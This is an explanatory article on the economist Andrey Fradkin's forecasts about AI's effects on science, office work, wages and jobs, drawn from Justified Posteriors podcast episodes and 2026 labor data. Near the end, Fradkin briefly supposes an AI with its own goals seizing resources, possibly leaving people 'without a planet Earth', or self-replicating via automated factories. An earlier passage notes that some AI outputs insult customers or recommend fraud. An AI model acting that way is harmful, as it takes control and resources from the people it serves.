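Fradkin was more cautious about AI working alone. In Justified Posteriors' *Anecdotes from AI Supercharged Science*, also from November 2025, he predicted that in five years scientists would still use AI mainly by working with it. Benzell expected AI to be working on its own by then, at least within established theories. Fradkin called that the "Holy Grail" but pointed out that many sciences need physical experiments or very accurate simulations.

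The episode was about *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies. In one, researchers asked GPT-5 to improve a published mathematical bound of 1/*L*. GPT-5 reached 1.5/*L*, short of the best known result of 1.7/*L*. Benzell thought the result was mixed. Fradkin was impressed, because few people can do mathematics at that level and most scientists need much easier math. He described the AI as a "thought partner".

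He said he would be astonished by a result such as AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. He also said that a fair number of experts expected AI to solve Millennium Problems, which carry million-dollar prizes, by 2030. One year later, in November 2026, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a major question in the theory of computation since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

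Both VP ≠ VNP proofs came with versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Benzell had thought that translating AI's arguments into such a language was the main bottleneck. Fradkin disagreed, saying that researchers at the frontier were already combining AI with such languages, and he seems to have been right.

His prediction about working with AI is harder to judge. Aaronson also describes a new algorithm by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that their part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. They were still working with AI, but the division of labor was very different from the one Fradkin described in 2025, when he supplied the ideas and the model did the follow-up. In mathematics, his prediction may hold only in that people are still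 named as authors. It seems more likely to hold in fields such as biology, where somebody has to run the experiment.

### Has he changed his mind?

Fradkin expressed a similar view in June 2026, when he and Benzell discussed *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, with the economist Kevin Bryan. Fradkin thought the book was a little too pessimistic about the technology and a little too optimistic about how fast society would adopt it, and he cited driverless cars as the perfect example. Bryan said that the main obstacle to getting value from AI was fitting it into organizations, which is close to what Fradkin had said about GATE.

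A month earlier, Benzell and Fradkin had interviewed Seb Krier, a policy lead at Google DeepMind, in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*. Krier doubted that current AI was truly creative. Fradkin worried that critics kept changing the standard, saying that nobody had a benchmark for creativity and that a language model already writes more entertaining stories than a random person. He also asked what evidence would convince Krier that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a more profound change than Krier thought, but he didn't offer a forecast of his own.

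The hosts returned to growth in other 2026 episodes. In May, they discussed forecasts of AI progress by 2030 and GDP growth by 2050 with the economist Avi Goldfarb. In August, they read a paper by Philip Trammell and a coauthor on whether GDP growth is misleading about quality of life. Benzell had pointed out in the GATE episode that GDP can miss improvements in quality, which matters for any bet on explosive growth. In October, Trammell joined them to discuss recursive self-improvement and a global AI treaty. The Justified Posteriors site lists no new odds from Fradkin for the August or October episode, so his 2025 estimates remain the clearest record of his views on these questions.

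## How does he think AI is changing work and productivity?

Fradkin expects AI to get better at office tasks much faster than it changes office jobs. He explained why in November 2025, when he and Benzell discussed GDPval, OpenAI's test of how well AI does work that companies pay professionals to do.

### GDPval

GDPval consists of about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations, which together pay about $3 trillion a year in the US. OpenAI recruited professionals to write the tasks and others to check that they were realistic. In one task, a manufacturing engineer must design equipment for testing a truck that reels out cable in mines, and present the design in a PDF. An AI and a human professional each do the task, and another expert spends about an hour deciding whose work is better. OpenAI made these comparisons for 220 of the tasks, which take a professional almost seven hours on average.

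The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, scored 47.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to Justified Posteriors' *Evaluating GDPVal, OpenAI's Eval for Economic Value*. The hosts call the score a win rate, though it also counts ties. GPT-4o, an older model that many ChatGPT users had until that summer, scored about 10%.

Fradkin had expected about 10% for the newest models too, even with careful prompting. He had often tried to make documents and slides with AI and rarely got what he wanted on the first attempt. After reading the paper, he raised his estimate to 30%, and Benzell raised his to 25%. Fradkin kept his estimate below the paper's figures because OpenAI had graded only 220 of the tasks, and he assumed they weren't randomly selected.

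He was also bothered that two experts who judged the same pair of answers agreed only about 70% of the time. (The transcript credits this point to Benzell, but it swaps the two speakers' names there.) The judges may not have tried hard enough, or experts may like different kinds of work. If their tastes differ, an AI that pleases the average judge may still not produce what a particular boss or client wants.

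OpenAI also estimated how much time and money a professional would save by asking the AI first and then checking its work. For someone who can prompt GPT-5 as often as needed, the hosts read out improvements of 39% in speed and 63% in cost. These figures are ratios. Work done 1.39 times as fast takes about 28% less time, and a 63% improvement in cost means spending about 39% less. With a single prompt, the improvements were only 12% and 18%. GPT-4o saved neither time nor money, because people had to redo so much of its work.

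The experts attributed 2.7% of the AI's losses to catastrophic errors, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, so at that rate it would lose about 1.7% of all tasks because of such errors. Fradkin thought this was much worse than a well-paid professional would do, but he pointed out that companies already have other people check most work before it goes out.

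### The trouble with meetings

Benzell guessed that AI was on its way to automating about a third of the work in these occupations, or a trillion dollars' worth a year. Fradkin, who had recently started at Amazon, replied that he spent much of his working time in meetings and that AI couldn't attend them for him.

Fradkin thinks organizations ultimately produce decisions about how to use their resources, and that reports and slides only help them make those decisions. Meetings also build agreement and make sure everyone knows the reasons for a decision, which can matter even when the chief executive has already decided. AI could therefore save many hours of preparation without eliminating the jobs of the people who do it. In GDPval, Claude seemed to beat private detectives at their own tasks. Fradkin wondered whether detectives would really lose their jobs, or whether they were just good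 at investigating and bad at making presentations.

Benzell had a good answer to the point about meetings. If a company doesn't need Fradkin to do any work, it doesn't need to coordinate him either. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may have to agree, while a team of five has only 10 pairs, so if AI lets a company shrink its teams, much of the coordination disappears too. Fradkin accepted this, and said that new organizations built around AI might not need such meetings at all. His argument therefore applies mostly to existing companies, for as long as they take to reorganize. He made a similar point in early 2026 about AI job interviews, which he thought would be of little use outside call centers until firms reorganized hiring.

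The hosts also predicted what share of people whose jobs mainly produce documents, slides and designs would still make them "by hand" rather than manage AI agents two years later, in late 2027. Fradkin first said 90%, then lowered his estimate to 85%. Benzell stayed at 95%. Fradkin's estimate excluded programmers. Both hosts counted going back and forth with an AI all day as working by hand, so the category could include someone who used AI for nearly everything.

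He reasoned that many people avoid even very useful tools and that organizations are slow to change their habits. He called this "almost orthogonal to how capable the models are", meaning better AI would make little difference over two years.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%, far below the GDPval scores from the same autumn. That gap supported Fradkin's suspicion that GDPval made AI look better than it was. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

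Fradkin's 30% estimate was for the models of 2025 and is probably too low for the best models now. The index doesn't test his argument about meetings, though, because a freelancer usually delivers a finished product and leaves the client to debate it internally. It also doesn't show how many office workers have handed their work over to agents, which is the subject of his 2027 forecast.

### Writing code and releasing software

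Programming is a useful test of his argument because programmers took up AI early. In July 2026, the hosts read "Writing Code vs. Shipping Code", in which Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and others study how successive generations of AI coding tools affect productivity. Demirer also worked with Fradkin on the market for language models. On the Justified Posteriors site, the episode's title is a question about whether AI is replacing programmers or boosting them.

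Writing code is only part of releasing software, just as making slides is only part of reaching a decision. A team also has to decide what to build and check that it works. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time the team needs for a release. If AI made that part instant and changed nothing else, the team could release at most 1.43 times as much software. To release more than that, the team would have to speed up the other 70%.

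*The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (Thompson, 2026) reports that employment in software engineering was still growing in May 2026. That could be because programmers do much more than write code, or because companies want more software when it gets cheaper to make. Either way, the number of jobs can rise while AI takes over a large part of the work.

### What happens if AI can do everything?

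Arguments about meetings and adoption don't help much if AI can eventually do every kind of work. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computing power, including the robots it controls, keeps growing without limit and can do any job. Fradkin attended the conference on transformative AI where Restrepo presented the paper, and the hosts discussed it in autumn 2025.

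Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which must keep increasing for the economy to keep growing, and accessory work, which can stay fixed while the economy grows.

Suppose that musicians give concerts worth 60 a year and machines make other things worth 40. Workers then get 60% of total income, about their share today. Concerts are accessory work, since machine output can keep growing without more concerts. The musicians still earn 60 as it grows, but their share of total income falls to 6% when machine output reaches 940 and to 1% when it reaches 5,940.

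Now suppose that people approve shipments instead. Each unit of output needs an approval, and people can give only 100 a year, so output stays at 100 no matter how many machines there are. Approval is bottleneck work, so it is worth using computing power for it until people no longer limit output.

Restrepo concludes that machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some accessory work, because the computing power needed to replace them is worth more elsewhere. Labor's share of income falls toward zero.

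Fradkin found the word "bottleneck" confusing here. Most people at the conference used it for a small step that AI can't do, such as supplying a bank account number, while Restrepo's example was exploring space.

He also doubted that one could infer much from the result about any particular date. In Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, he called it "pretty unlikely" that the labor share would be below 1% a hundred years after AGI, and the paper hardly changed his mind. Benzell put the chance at under 10%, though he thought the share would very likely fall to between 5% and 20%.

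Whether a hundred years is long enough depends on growth. In the concert example, total income has to rise sixtyfold for the labor share to reach 1%, which takes about 140 years at 3% annual growth but only 16 at 30%. Fradkin's skepticism is reasonable if growth stays close to normal, but he didn't rule out very fast growth after AGI. When Benzell took comfort from the steady growth in Restrepo's model, Fradkin replied that nothing in it would stop an AI from building an automated factory and "tripling itself over the course of a week". If he takes that possibility seriously, he should be less confident that the labor share will stay above 1%.

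The example also assumes concerts never get more expensive. Rich people might pay a lot more for things made by humans, which would slow the fall. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, describes an experiment on this in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with him and Philip Trammell. People would pay much more for a one-off art print by a person than for one by AI. When they heard there were 500 copies, they would pay much less for the human print but the same for the AI print. So being made by a person adds value, but less when the work feels less personal.

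Trammell expects the share of spending that goes to people to stay small, because machines will keep supplying new things to buy. Fradkin pictured people making art for each other while AI explored the universe and cured cancer. He thought such work might matter more for people's sense of purpose than for their income.

Workers can still be well paid if they receive a small share of a very large total income. The show notes describe Fradkin as agnostic about wages, but in the transcript he gives about an 80% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI, compared with Benzell's 70%. Fradkin gave no new estimate after discussing the paper.

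Although Fradkin was optimistic, he rejected Restrepo's argument that wages can't fall, calling it "a ridiculous argument". Restrepo reasons that people could always break away and run their own economy without AI, so they would never have to accept less than they earn today. Fradkin said that if AI had its own goals and needed resources to explore space, "we might find ourselves without a planet Earth". If AI did what people wanted, in his view, they could live well from owning it even if their labor was worth almost nothing. He therefore thought the model should include who owns and controls AI, since nobody seriously worries about a future in which people are infinitely rich and fully in charge.

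### Jobs and policy in 2026

By June 2026, Fradkin had also written a blog post on how well economists can forecast AI's effect on jobs, with Andrew Koh and Brian Jabarian, who ran the AI interview experiment. According to Imas in *What remains scarce after AGI*, they found disagreement in every direction and recommended prediction markets, which combine many people's forecasts, over individual economists' views.

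A *Wall Street Journal* panel of 16 economists was similarly divided. Bharat Chandar reports in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that five expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected growth. Chandar was one of the five, but he was thinking about 50 years ahead and expected that many people would be rich enough not to need a job. Someone who expected mass unemployment next year could have given the same answer. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), a larger survey, found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

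This uncertainty makes it hard to design help for workers. Fradkin and Benzell discussed the problem with the labor economist Ioana Marinescu in June 2026. She proposes longer unemployment benefits, retraining, and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay for two years when someone takes a lower-paid job. If jobs disappear permanently, she would add a cash payment to everyone, funded by a small tax on the digital sector.

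In that interview, Fradkin asked whether the jobs people moved into would still exist two years later. He also worried about moral hazard, the risk that insured people take less care to avoid a loss. He said that full insurance would be expensive and that people should be making choices now in anticipation of AI. Marinescu answered that moral hazard matters less when unemployment is high, because people who search harder for work at such times mostly take jobs from one another.

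According to the show notes, he also objects that "we can't afford UBI" (universal basic income). Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost over $3 trillion a year, around a tenth of GDP. That would be very hard to fund today, but much easier if AI made the economy several times larger. Marinescu's proposed payment would start much smaller.

Fradkin was less worried that AI would leave people too poor to buy what it produces. Imas described how this might happen in the Justified Posteriors episode *Alex Imas*, from the first half of 2026. AI would move income from workers to the owners of capital, who spend less of each extra dollar, so companies would cut production and the economy would shrink. Fradkin replied that any competent central bank would prevent this by increasing demand. He also expected very rich people to keep wanting things, including huge projects like a Dyson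 sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy. Imas largely agreed and said he had meant to show how many things would have to go wrong at once.

Daron Acemoglu, whom the hosts interviewed in September, puts more weight on what companies choose to build. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*, Acemoglu (2026) argues that AI need not increase inequality as earlier digital technology did if society steers it away from excessive automation and toward "pro-worker AI". Fradkin's argument about meetings instead implies that many jobs will survive for a while even if companies try to automate as much as they can, because organizations need people to agree on things.

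### What the job figures show

So far, AI has had little visible effect on total employment. In July 2026, the hosts interviewed Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, under the title "No AI Jobs Apocalypse (Yet)". Her team had studied whether the mix of occupations in the US was changing unusually fast. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a broadly stable labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. In Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025), Gimbel blamed the weak job market on a slowing economy, an aging population and lower immigration.

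Overall figures can hide damage to particular groups. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), a paper by Chandar, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen found early signs that AI was hurting entry-level workers. *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a Brookings review, calls such claims premature. Part of the difficulty is deciding which jobs are exposed to AI. Fortune (2026) counts five measures that give different results, partly because some are based on what AI could do and others on what people use it for.

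More recent figures are mixed. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, HRD America reports. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Fortune*'s "Goldman crunches the layoff math". That is roughly one for every 800 people in the labor force, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

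These numbers fit Fradkin's view that jobs change slowly, but don't show that his explanation is right. Employment would look much the same if companies were simply slow to adopt AI, or if AI still made too many mistakes to be trusted. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which pools predictions much as Fradkin and his coauthors recommend, expect the effect to grow. Their median forecast is for US employment to be up 1% in 2027, down 0.5% in 2030 and down 4% in 2035.
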